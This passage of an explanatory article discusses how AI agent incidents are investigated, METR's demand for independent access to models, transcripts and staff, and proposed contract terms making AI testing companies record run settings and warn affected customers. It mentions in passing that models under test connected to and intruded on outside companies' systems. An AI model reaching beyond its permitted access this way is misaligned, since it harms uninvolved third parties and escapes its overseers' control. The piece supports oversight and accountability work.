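*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of information that help explain an incident: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Public reports usually leave out the most useful information, such as the model's reasoning, because it may be sensitive.

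After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. The disputes over Irregular's environment show why each of these matters. Anthropic has published Mythos 5's transcript, but only someone who can run the model can repeat the experiments on that transcript. Investigators would need the environment's settings to establish what was open. Interviews may be the only way to find out what Anthropic meant when it blamed the connection partly on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular.

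Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from this investigation.

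### A right to be told later

OpenAI learned of its incident two days after Anthropic had alerted the supplier they shared. A smaller customer of a testing company might never hear about a fault that someone else's test had exposed. A commentary in SC Media proposes that contracts for AI testing should prevent this with three terms:

- The testing company keeps a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards.
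- It notifies every customer whose runs used a seriously faulty configuration, even if the fault came to light in another customer's test.
- On request, it checks a customer's past runs against the faulty configuration and reports which ones were affected.

Under the terms suggested for Northway's model supplier, Northway would learn of changes as they happen. The last of these terms covers past runs, and it depends on the first, because a company can't check past runs if it never recorded which settings they used. A promise that the environment is sealed can't replace this record, because the record is needed when that promise turns out to be false.

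The proposal is sensible and should take little effort if the testing company records the settings automatically. But suppliers would need to keep the records for a long time. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so a supplier that deleted its records after six months could not have said which other customers had used the same settings. The proposal would also need to define a serious fault clearly, or suppliers might report every trivial error or decide that nothing qualified.

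Only customers would have this right. The companies whose systems the models entered had no contract with Irregular or the developers, and the two that Anthropic reached did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. It would also help to require the testing company to keep its records of outgoing traffic for the same period, so that it could identify and warn outsiders too.
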